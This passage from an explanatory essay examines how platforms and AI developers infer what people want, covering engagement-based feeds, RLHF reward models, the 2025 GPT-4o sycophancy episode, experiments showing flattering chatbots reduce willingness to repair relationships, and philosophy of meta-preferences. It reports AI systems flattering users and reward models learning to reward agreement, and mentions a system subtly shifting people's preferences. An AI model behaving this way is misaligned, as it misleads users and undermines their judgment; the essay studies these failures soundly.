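| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but Epstein and colleagues note that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. They suggest that people reply to posts they object to, the algorithm shows them more such posts, and they reply again. This is plausible but untested, since the study is correlational and its data on individual actions came from only 149 people.

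If this explanation is right, impulse may not be the main problem. Someone can write a careful reply to correct a claim she finds offensive. Her reply is deliberate, and the algorithm is wrong only if it counts the reply as evidence that she wants to see more claims like it. Using only deliberate actions wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the algorithm would still need a correct model of why people reply.

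### Return visits

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so how often people visit can reveal differences between them that session lengths don't. Suppose the value of Ana's and Ben's alternatives, W, varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 4. Ana opens the app whenever W is below 3.33, which happens on 83% of days. Ben opens it only when W is below 1.33, which happens on 33% of days, even though his sessions looked the same as Ana's.

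Agarwal, Usunier, Lazaric and Nickel (2024) develop this idea in *System-2 Recommenders*. They propose inferring utility from whether people come back instead of from how much they engage. Their method uses a temporal point process, a statistical model of when events happen. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) presents a related model, in which a user interacts more often if the recommendations are worth more to her than some threshold, and less often if they are worth less.

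Inferring utility from return visits requires assuming that returning isn't a habit. If Ben also opened the app automatically on three quarters of the days when he would rather do something else, he too would visit on 83% of days, and the platform would overestimate how much he values the app. This is a realistic worry, since the phone-use experiment found evidence of habit formation. Waiting longer doesn't necessarily help, because a habit of checking the app at breakfast can last for years, whereas a surge of interest in one gossip story may fade within days.

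People also end up on a platform without having decided to go there. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a user who follows a friend's link from another platform and may start watching the video before system 2 is involved. A notification can have a similar effect because it works as a cue.

### What platforms reward now

Some large platforms now try to optimize for more than the next click. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, describe a Spotify system that recommends podcasts people are likely to keep listening to over 60 days. Waiting two months to judge each new show would be impractical, so the system predicts the final outcome from the first days of listening and updates the prediction as more data arrive. The paper reports that this approach did better in an A/B test and that Spotify now uses it.

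In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behavior that predicts more frequent visits to Pinterest, where people browse and save images. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted this increase. Clicking on a lot of images also predicted it, but after the researchers adjusted for how many images people had seen, more clicking predicted a lower chance of the increase.

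Pinterest then changed its ranking to reward the behavior that predicted that users would return, and tested the changes on 1.5% of its traffic for three to four weeks. Rewarding sessions in which people went on to download or screenshot images raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36%, and weekly active users by about 0.1%. Another change penalized images that people opened and almost immediately closed. At first the cutoff was one second for everyone, and less frequent users engaged less and returned less often. After Pinterest shortened the cutoff to half a second for those users, total time in the app rose by 0.35%, and people hid or reported fewer images.

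These experiments are good evidence that the changes made people use Pinterest more. People also hid and reported fewer images, which suggests that they saw less that they disliked. But the main measures of success were sessions, time and active users, and a stronger habit could raise all three. Wang and colleagues also found that people returned about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. They call this finding observational, and the same pattern would appear if heavy users both stayed longer and came back sooner, whether or not they were glad to.

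Pinterest also applied the new rewards to its notifications, which raised weekly active users by about 0.11%. A platform that chooses notifications that bring people back can't treat every return as independent evidence that they valued the last visit.

Netflix's researchers are more cautious about what engagement means. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026), they estimate that replacing current recommendations with a list of popular titles would reduce engagement by 12%. They treat engagement as a good proxy for the value of recommendations to the company, because it correlates with whether customers stay. But they decline to make precise claims about the value to users, because their model doesn't distinguish between the reasons a recommendation might lead someone to watch.

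Platforms also use surveys. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts on seven major platforms, who agreed that many companies predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in their rankings, and that this can help keep users. But survey answers are much rarer than clicks, and engagement still has the most influence on rankings. People often say they don't want hostile political posts, and in an experiment by Piccardi and others, which Milli and colleagues also cite, moving such posts lower in people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much they liked and shared posts.

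### Users who train the feed

Some users know that the feed learns from them and deliberately skip items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worthwhile. In the model, a user's deliberate system 2 decides whether to start an item, but the impulsive system 1 decides how long to stay. The algorithm is given how each type of user behaves and is set to maximize total viewing time.

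Suppose a woman gets a reward of 10 from a lecture and 8 from a gossip clip, but watches a lecture for five minutes on average and a clip for ten. If she starts everything the feed offers, clips produce more viewing time, so an algorithm that maximizes viewing time will show her clips instead of lectures. To change that, she has to skip more than half the clips, giving up a reward of 8 each time in return for better recommendations later.

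When most other users prefer clips, skipping is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali measures this by her *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is her discount factor from one item to the next. The horizon must be greater than

r(lecture) / (r(lecture) − r(clip))

where r is the reward from each item. Here the threshold is 10/2 = 5 items. If clips were worth 9 to her, it would be 10, because there would be less to gain from switching to lectures. If her horizon is too short, she watches every clip, just as someone who really prefers clips would, and the algorithm keeps recommending them.

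A button for signaling disinterest makes it easier to steer the feed, even if pressing it is a nuisance. If pressing it lowers a woman's utility by 1, the horizon she needs in order to steer falls from 5 items to 3.5. With a horizon of 4 items, she would therefore give in to the clips without the button but steer the feed with it. She could also keep watching nearly half the clips, because she can signal her preference with the button instead of skipping them all.

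These results are theoretical and assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm correctly anticipates their strategies. Milli and colleagues cite studies showing that, in practice, people often struggle to get the recommendations they say they want, even when platforms provide controls.

Steering also makes clicks harder to interpret. The woman enjoys gossip clips almost as much as lectures, but she may skip every gossip clip so that the feed shows her fewer of them. An observer who assumes that she clicks on whatever she enjoys would wrongly conclude that she dislikes gossip.

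## Reward models trained on human ratings

A chatbot trained on users' ratings of its answers also learns from their mistakes, because people can misjudge which answer serves them. Ratings still seem to be better evidence of what people want than the clicks that train a feed, since people who rate an answer have at least stopped to judge it.

In the usual procedure, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores answers to predict which ones people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Researchers call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

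### How flattery enters the score

The standard formula for learning from comparisons is the *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, give it in this form:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1, so only the difference between the scores matters. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer). For a single comparison, this quantity is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points below.

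Suppose a man asks for comments on a job application. A frank answer points out a serious mistake and is worth 1 to him. A flattering answer mentions the mistake only in passing and is worth 0.5. If raters chose by usefulness alone, they would prefer the frank answer in 62% of comparisons. But if praise adds 1 to how good any answer that contains it seems, the flattering answer seems worth 1.5, and raters prefer it in 62% of comparisons. The reward model then learns to score the flattering answer 0.5 higher than the frank one, and a chatbot trained on those scores learns to flatter.

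In general, if raters judge an answer by its usefulness q plus a bonus b for flattery, the reward function that fits their choices best is

r = q + b × (1 if the answer flatters, 0 if it doesn't)

More raters would only give a more precise estimate of an answer's quality plus the bonus raters give for flattery. When answers are compared, that bonus cancels out only if they all flatter equally. A confident tone can raise the score in the same way if raters can't check the facts and take confidence as a sign of accuracy.

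The comparisons also don't show that the bonus is a mistake. Someone who values encouragement for its own sake would make the same choices as someone misled by praise, so treating b as an error to remove is a normative assumption.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

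OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, which measure such things as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A useful signal can make the combined reward favor flattery if it gets too much weight. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores the flattering answer 1.5 points above the frank one. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the primary one, the frank answer still scores 0.25 points higher overall. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores 0.5 points higher.

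Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for it. OpenAI released the model based on the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will block a release over a model's behavior even if the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good.

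OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But someone could stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that always takes his side, so assessing satisfaction later doesn't guarantee a better measure of what he wants.

This is a case report, not a controlled test. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent training data. OpenAI says each change may have contributed, and calls its explanation an "early assessment". The account doesn't compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained with the thumbs signal, which would be needed to isolate the signal's effect. It is better evidence that user approval can fail to reveal a problem than that training on user approval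 caused this one.

### People prefer the answer that takes their side

Controlled experiments have since tested whether agreement itself makes people rate an answer more highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The paper also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged the writers of these posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

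They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed their answers, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

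| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rating of the reply's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to return to it. Tone did not significantly affect their judgments of the dispute. When people thought a reply came from an AI system, they trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much. In an exploratory analysis of the letters participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

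Cheng and colleagues assigned the replies at random, so these effects come from the replies and not from the kind of person who seeks flattery. This provides the causal evidence that the GPT-4o case lacks, at least for the link between agreement and ratings, but Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on those ratings.

It is harder to show that the higher-rated replies served people worse. In the imagined disputes, a reply counted as worse if it contradicted the judgment of Reddit users. In the live chats, nobody independently judged who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. The experiments also measured what participants intended to do, not whether they repaired a relationship. They had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from people liking endorsement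 and how much from disliking criticism.

Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest". This suggests that some of them gave high ratings because they mistakenly believed the replies were accurate, rather than because they knowingly chose comfort over accuracy. Researchers could test this by telling people how impartial readers had judged the dispute before asking them to rate the reply. If the extra half point or so disappeared, it probably came from the mistaken belief. If it remained, people might value the support, or might just enjoy it in the moment.

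### Three ways to model the rater

In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox and colleagues (2022) study raters who compare short clips of an agent's behavior. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, but Knox and colleagues assume that they prefer the one with less regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible behavior.

Suppose a robot is three steps from a meal with a reward of 10, and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it steps towards the meal, and in the other it steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −1, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each equally often. But the step towards the meal has a regret of 0, while the step away has a regret of 2, because the robot must now take two extra steps. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the clip of the robot stepping towards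 the meal 88% of the time. The usual model could fit that preference only by adding a reward for stepping in the right direction.

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine a reward function equivalent to the true one, which the usual model can't guarantee. Their model also predicted real people's choices better. To distinguish error from preference, they assume that raters know the best behavior and deviate from the regret formula only at random.

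Modeling human comparisons by regret doesn't help with flattery. If a conversation consists of a single answer, the regret of that answer is the highest possible score minus its own score. The highest score cancels when we compare two answers, so the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula and the whole flattery bonus remains.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the data, such as the rater's identity or mood. It proves that when there is hidden context, standard reward models rank answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives and ignores how much is at stake for each person.

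For example, suppose a flattering answer is 1 point better than a frank one for 70% of people but 10 points worse for the other 30%. If everyone chooses what is better for them, the flattering answer wins 70% of comparisons, even though it leaves people 2.3 points worse off on average. The paper's solution is to learn a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that the answer's value varies between people or circumstances. In the paper's experiments, this made chatbots less vulnerable to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

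This method can detect a bias only if the bias varies between contexts. If praise sways every rater equally, the range stays narrow and the bias goes undetected. Even when ratings vary, somebody has to decide which context reveals what people want. If a rater likes praise when she is tired and frank criticism when she is rested, the method can detect the disagreement but can't determine which of her ratings is mistaken.

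Causal methods try to remove *spurious features*, which correlate with good ratings without causing them. If the correct answers to math problems in the training data are usually long, a reward model may learn to reward length. Yang and colleagues describe earlier methods that separate length from quality or penalize the reward model for relying on features the researcher has listed. These methods assume that the researcher has correctly identified which features reflect bias rather than preference.

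Yang and colleagues try to do without a list. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal representation of each answer into two parts and uses only the first to compute the score. A second predictor predicts people's ratings from the other part, and training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. Training also ensures that the two parts together still describe the answer, and it penalizes unnecessary detail in the first part. The paper reports more accurate reward models, better chatbots after training, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

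CausalRM assumes that biases don't cause the ratings. That is plausible for response length in mathematics, but Cheng and colleagues found that agreement does raise ratings. When a feature helps predict what raters choose, training pushes it out of the second part, so it should end up in the part that determines the score. The penalty on detail may still remove a weak preference for flattery, which could explain some of the reported improvement. But CausalRM would treat a strong, consistent preference for flattery like any other cause of people's preferences.

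Comparing only equally flattering answers would cancel the bonus from the job application example. These comparisons would provide no evidence about what flattery is worth, so the developer would have to choose a value. Zero might be sensible for an editor's comments but less so for a message to someone grieving.

### Language models as judges of what people want

A developer could also ask a language model to infer someone's wants from her actions. This requires the model to allow for human error in its predictions. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models available in spring 2024, using 9,831 choices that people had already made between gambles.

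When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, the models predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher average payoff. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with that rule at 0.94, but people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. The predictions and the actual choices correlated at 0.61. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

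Human irrationality explains only part of this gap. Someone who takes a guaranteed $5 over a coin flip for $11 gives up 50 cents on average, but she may simply dislike risk. A model that expects her to take the coin flip may be wrong about her tastes as well as her errors.

A second task tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. The language models ranked 47 choices between groups of candies by how strongly each showed a liking for a particular candy. Taking that candy instead of two others, for instance, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is available. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking, which had a correlation of 0.98 with models that assume nearly rational choice. People therefore tend to interpret others' choices as rational even though their own often aren't, and the language models made similar inferences. So, as with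 Evans and colleagues' restaurant program, agreeing with human judges doesn't show that a language model's inferences are right.

The candy task did not include temptation or habit. People who read about the donut shop could recognize a lapse when they had reason to expect one, and a language model might too if it were given the whole story.

There is some evidence that later models still overestimate how rational people are. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes a study in which models played a guessing game. In a common version, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the average is 36, the winning number is 24, but a player who expects everyone to reason perfectly will pick 0. The models often lost because they played as if their opponents were more logical than those opponents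 actually were. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists the models, all from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Research from 2026 mostly tests how models choose for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models maximize expected gains when they reason before answering, unless told otherwise. Bini and colleagues (2026), in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, report that more advanced models answer questions about preferences more like humans do, but often answer questions about beliefs rationally.

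In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4, choices between standard and premium products. Describing the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, rather than as routine, more than doubled how often the average model chose the premium product. People's choices shift in the same direction. Theory predicts that such descriptions make people care less about price and more about quality, but only 26% of the combinations of model and description that could be analyzed showed both changes. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce the models' sensitivity to context.

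None of this shows what the newer models would predict about people. A model could maximize its own expected gains and still correctly predict that a person won't, or it could be swayed by a product description and fail to allow for the same effect in a shopper. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that people's choices between gambles are much closer to the rational standard when the odds are implicit than when they are stated, so a single correction to the predictions for human irrationality would be too large in one setting or too small in the other.

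## Stated preferences, endorsement and preferences about preferences

Someone who enjoyed a chatbot's flattery but would rather have heard the truth can't express that with a thumbs-up button, but could easily say it in words. Similarly, a woman who smokes every day could tell an observer at least four different things about her smoking.

| Kind of report | What she might say | What it describes |
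|---|---|---|
| What she wants | "I want a cigarette." | A craving or a considered desire |
| What she expects to choose | "I'll have one at lunch." | Her future behavior |
| Whether she endorses that choice | "I shouldn't." | Her judgment of the choice |
| Which desires she wants to have | "I wish I didn't want them." | A meta-preference |

She can say all four without contradicting herself. An observer who waits until lunch can check only the forecast. The last two can also differ, since she may approve of a cigarette with an old friend and still wish she had no desire to smoke. It is often unclear which kind of report a survey contains. In the Twitter audit, people said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like the ones they had read, and a "yes" could have meant that the tweets attracted them or that they approved of them.

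### Wanting to want something else

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made preferences about preferences central to his theory of free will. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do or have something, such as a drug. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. Frankfurt was most interested in *second-order volitions*, which means wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. In one of his examples, a doctor who treats addicts wants to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients better, but he doesn't want the craving to make him take it. He has a second-order desire for the craving, but no second-order volition in its favor.

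Frankfurt compared two addicts who both take the drug. The *unwilling addict* wants his desire to abstain to win. The *wanton* may also have conflicting desires but, as a Pomona College course page explains, has no preference about which wins. Only the unwilling addict can say that he takes the drug because of "a force other than his own". An observer who sees both men take the drug equally often can't tell which is which.

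According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, the unwilling addict lacks free will because the desire that moves him isn't the one he wants to be moved by. In one sense he still does what he wants, since he acts on one of his own desires whether or not he takes the drug. A helper who brings him the drug therefore satisfies a real desire of his but works against the one he wants to act on.

Richard Jeffrey put a similar idea into the language of decision theory in *Preference among Preferences*, which appeared in The Journal of Philosophy (1974). If "she prefers smoking to abstaining" is a statement that can be true or false, she can also prefer that it be false. With ≻ for "is preferred to", a smoker might have both of these preferences:

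- smoking ≻ abstaining
- (abstaining ≻ smoking) ≻ (smoking ≻ abstaining)

The two preferences are consistent because the first ranks actions and the second ranks ways she could be. She could also prefer having the second preference to not having it.

Some philosophers doubt that a rational person could prefer smoking and also want to prefer abstaining. If she ranks smoking first after taking everything into account, a preference for abstaining would lead her to an option she considers worse. She might still want that preference for its side effects, for example if her craving spoils long meetings. A simpler explanation is that her ranking doesn't take everything into account. In Berridge and Robinson's terms, she "wants" the cigarette and has a cognitive desire to abstain.

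Meta-preferences can affect behavior. If a pill could remove the desire to smoke, the unwilling smoker would buy it and a contented one would not. Buying nicotine patches is an imperfect version of this test, because people who want to quit may not think patches work. Like signing a commitment contract, buying patches shows what someone hopes to do later, but it can also reflect pressure from a spouse or doctor.

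### How much one statement tells an observer

Suppose an observer knows only that a woman smokes fifteen cigarettes a day. The observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she is content to smoke, a 30% chance that she wants to quit but gives in to cravings, and a 20% chance that she wants to quit but lights up out of habit. All three explanations predict fifteen cigarettes a day, so watching her for another year won't change these probabilities.

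She then says, "I wish I could quit." Suppose that 90% of people who want to quit would say this when asked, as would 20% of contented smokers, perhaps out of politeness. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the statement and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For contentment this gives

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 18%

Now suppose her doctor asks, and she knows which answer he wants to hear. Under this pressure, 98% of people who want to quit say so, but 60% of contented smokers also say they want to quit.

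| Explanation | Before she speaks | After a frank conversation | After the doctor asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content to smoke | 50% | 18% | 38% |
| Wants to quit, gives in to cravings | 30% | 49% | 37% |
| Wants to quit, smokes out of habit | 20% | 33% | 25% |

One frank statement from her is better evidence of whether she wants to quit than a year of cigarette counts. But it doesn't help distinguish craving from habit, which stay in a ratio of 3 to 2. To distinguish them, the observer would have to ask something else, such as whether she notices an urge before she lights up.

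Social pressure makes her answer weaker evidence when it is the approved one and stronger evidence when it isn't. If she tells a friend that she has no wish to quit, the odds that she is content rise by a factor of 8 (0.8/0.1). If she tells the doctor the same thing, they rise by a factor of 20 (0.4/0.02). Repeating the question adds little, because the same pressure affects every answer. An observer who treated two frank statements that she wants to quit as independent would become 95% sure that she does, even if the second only repeated the first.

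The conclusion depends on how reliable the observer assumes smokers' answers are, and asking more smokers doesn't reveal their actual reliability. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that 68% of adult smokers in 2015 said they wanted to stop. This implies that about 69% really wanted to if their answers were as reliable as those in the frank conversation, but only 21% if they were as reliable as those in the doctor's office. The lower figure is hard to believe, since about 55% of smokers had tried to quit in the past year, and politeness would lead few people to go through withdrawal. But this argument assumes that an attempt to quit shows a desire to quit, which is also an assumption about how desires produce behavior.

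Speech is also behavior, so the impossibility theorem still applies. The indifferent planner could make someone say "I wish I could quit" no matter what she values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* connects the theorem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is never imply what ought to be. But testimony lets the observer rely on a different assumption, that people usually mean what they say when they have no reason to lie. This is easier to accept than a complete theory of how people err, and most of us already rely on it.

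### When people are wrong about themselves

Even sincere people can be mistaken about their preferences. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but on some trials he used sleight of hand to give them the other one. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they didn't notice, they often gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only that face had. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

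This is strong evidence against trusting people's explanations of their choices, because some of them can't have been true. It is weaker evidence against reports such as the smoker's. People had looked at each face for only a few seconds and had little at stake, whereas someone who has tried to quit four times has thought about it for years. If an interviewer told her that she had earlier said she loved smoking, she would probably object, though she might well defend a misreported answer about something she had barely considered.

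*Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice has real consequences. A 2005 meta-analysis by James Murphy and colleagues covered 28 studies that compared hypothetical with actual payments for the same goods. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35, so in a typical comparison people said they would pay $13.50 for something they valued at $10 when they had to pay. The ratio varied, and a few very large values pulled the average up to 2.6, so an analyst can't reliably correct for the bias by dividing every stated amount by the same number.

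The wording of a question can change the preferences people state, even if the facts stay the same. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When told that one program would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average outcome. When told instead that 400 people would die under that program, only 22% chose it. Neither figure is a better measure of how many people really prefer certainty.

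A report can also be accurate when someone makes it and out of date soon afterwards. Robert West and Taj Sohal found in a 2006 survey in England that almost half of smokers' attempts to quit were unplanned, and that these were more likely than planned attempts to last at least six months. So a smoker who says on Monday that she doesn't intend to quit may be telling the truth and still quit on Tuesday.

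These errors affect the four kinds of report differently. Hypothetical bias mostly concerns forecasts, which an observer can check against later behavior. An observer can't check reports of endorsement or meta-preferences this way.

### Why trust the higher-order desire?

A first-order desire may fail to represent a person, and so could her desire about that desire. In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson asked what gives second-order volitions any special connection to the person who has them. He argued that they are only more desires, and that she could be a wanton about them too, not caring which of them prevails. If she needs a third-order desire to endorse the second-order one, she needs a fourth to endorse the third, and so on without end.

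Frankfurt first said that a person ends the series of higher-order desires by committing herself decisively to one of her first-order desires. Watson replied that simply forbidding further questions is arbitrary. As Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later accepted that this part of his account had been "terribly obscure". He then compared the person to someone checking a sum, who could check it forever but has a good reason to stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same result. Similarly, a person can stop asking which desire to side with once she expects that more reflection wouldn't change her mind. Frankfurt also came to describe identification as a kind of *satisfaction*, in which a person has no wish to change her desires. This doesn't require another desire at a higher level. Peeters thinks that Frankfurt's later answers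 stop the regress but don't give sufficient grounds for what makes someone a person.

Watson himself thought the number of levels didn't matter. In his view, a person's *values*, her judgments of what is worth doing, represent her own standpoint in a way that her appetites don't. The unwilling smoker's wish to quit has authority because she thinks quitting is better, and she can think that without having any opinion about her desires.

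The regress is less of a problem for an observer than for a theory of personhood. If the smoker wants to quit, approves of wanting to and has felt this way for years, asking about still higher-order desires is unlikely to change the observer's conclusion. The observer should worry more that all of her answers may have the same source. Suppose a man sincerely wishes he weren't attracted to men, because his family taught him that such attraction was shameful. He may have no desire to change this second-order desire, yet many people would say that his first-order desire represents him better. An anonymous survey can remove the pressure to *report* an approved desire, but it can't remove the effect of years of pressure on which desires he wants to have.

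A rule that always favors the higher-order desire would therefore help the smoker and harm this man. To treat them differently, an observer has to judge how each came to have that desire, or how good it is for them, and neither judgment is in a person's report of what they want.

### Giving every desire a weight

Armstrong has proposed a procedure in which meta-preferences affect the result but don't fully determine it. It starts from *partial preferences*, which are comparisons people make in their minds between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Each has a weight that represents how strongly the person holds it. A system could discover many of them by asking short hypothetical questions, since longer ones might give people new preferences. The system then combines the partial preferences into a utility function, which gives every possible situation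 a score.

When preferences conflict, the procedure puts them on a common scale and adds them up according to their weights. Suppose a smoker's preference for having a cigarette has a weight of 5 and her preference for protecting her health has a weight of 4. On these two alone, the procedure favors smoking. She also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 3, that cravings shouldn't move her. Meta-preferences change the weights of the preferences below them. If this one subtracts its full weight from her preference for the cigarette, that preference falls to 2 and health outweighs it. If the meta-preference were only a vague wish with a weight of 0.5, the cigarette would still outweigh health, 4.5 to 4.

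*Full toy model for preference learning* works through the procedure with an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot's training was sloppy, so its preferences are incomplete and its answers vary somewhat with how a question is phrased. The procedure averages these answers and records how much they vary.

The robot also has a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, which is strong enough to eliminate its preferences about objects on the conveyor belt. A second meta-preference, that it should treat cubes and eggs symmetrically, is too weak to take full effect, so the final utility function is not quite symmetric.

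The designer also has to supply some of the answers in this example. The robot has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor, so the procedure gives the two categories the same average value. This gives some positions on the belt a positive value, although the robot dislikes seeing objects move along it. The post admits that this goes against common sense. In another case, the robot works alongside a second robot. Asked in advance, it doesn't care which of them sorts an object, but halfway through the job it wants to catch up with its partner. If the robot has no meta-preference about which answer should count, the procedure uses a default rule. The same dispute arises over Monday's and Tuesday's snacks, and Bernheim and Rangel concluded that choices alone can't settle it.

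Armstrong acknowledges that identifying preferences with comparisons inside people's mental models is itself a normative assumption, and that the procedure constructs a utility function rather than discovering an existing one. People can have preferences about how the procedure combines their preferences, but it needs some initial method to combine those too. He also expects that many people would reject a machine's account of what they really preferred because it came from a machine. One of his suggestions is that a system might subtly shift people's preferences towards the result if there were good reason to think it safe. Their later endorsement would then be worthless as evidence, since the system would have produced it.

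The weights are the weakest part of the proposal. If the smoker's meta-preference reduced the cigarette's weight by a tenth instead of subtracting 3, the cigarette would win. No measurement shows which rule is right, or how to compare the strength of a craving with the strength of a wish to be free of it. A commenter on the toy model adds that people have trouble using a scale consistently when values differ enormously, and may not realize it. The commenter would prefer a system that learned about such errors from something other than survey answers.

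### Asking which value is wiser

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a method meant to combine considered values without assigning them numerical weights. The paper defines a value as a set of criteria that someone pays attention to when choosing, and that matter to her for more than practical reasons. When she picks a restaurant for dinner with a close friend, she may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses something she cherishes.

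The participants were 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If they began with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices from their own lives or people they admired. It summarized each participant's answers on a *values card*, which the participant could edit. About 97% ended up with a card, including some who had started with statements such as "Abortion is murder."

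Participants next read three stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and judged whether the person had become wiser. If a majority thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. The researchers found the winning values with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by their links. If some participants think A is wiser than B, and others think C is wiser than A, C also gains from the first group's votes.

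This suggests another reply to the regress objection. People only have to recognize a particular change in their values as an improvement, for example because the new value explains what was important about the old one. They can do this without finding a highest value that justifies all the others.

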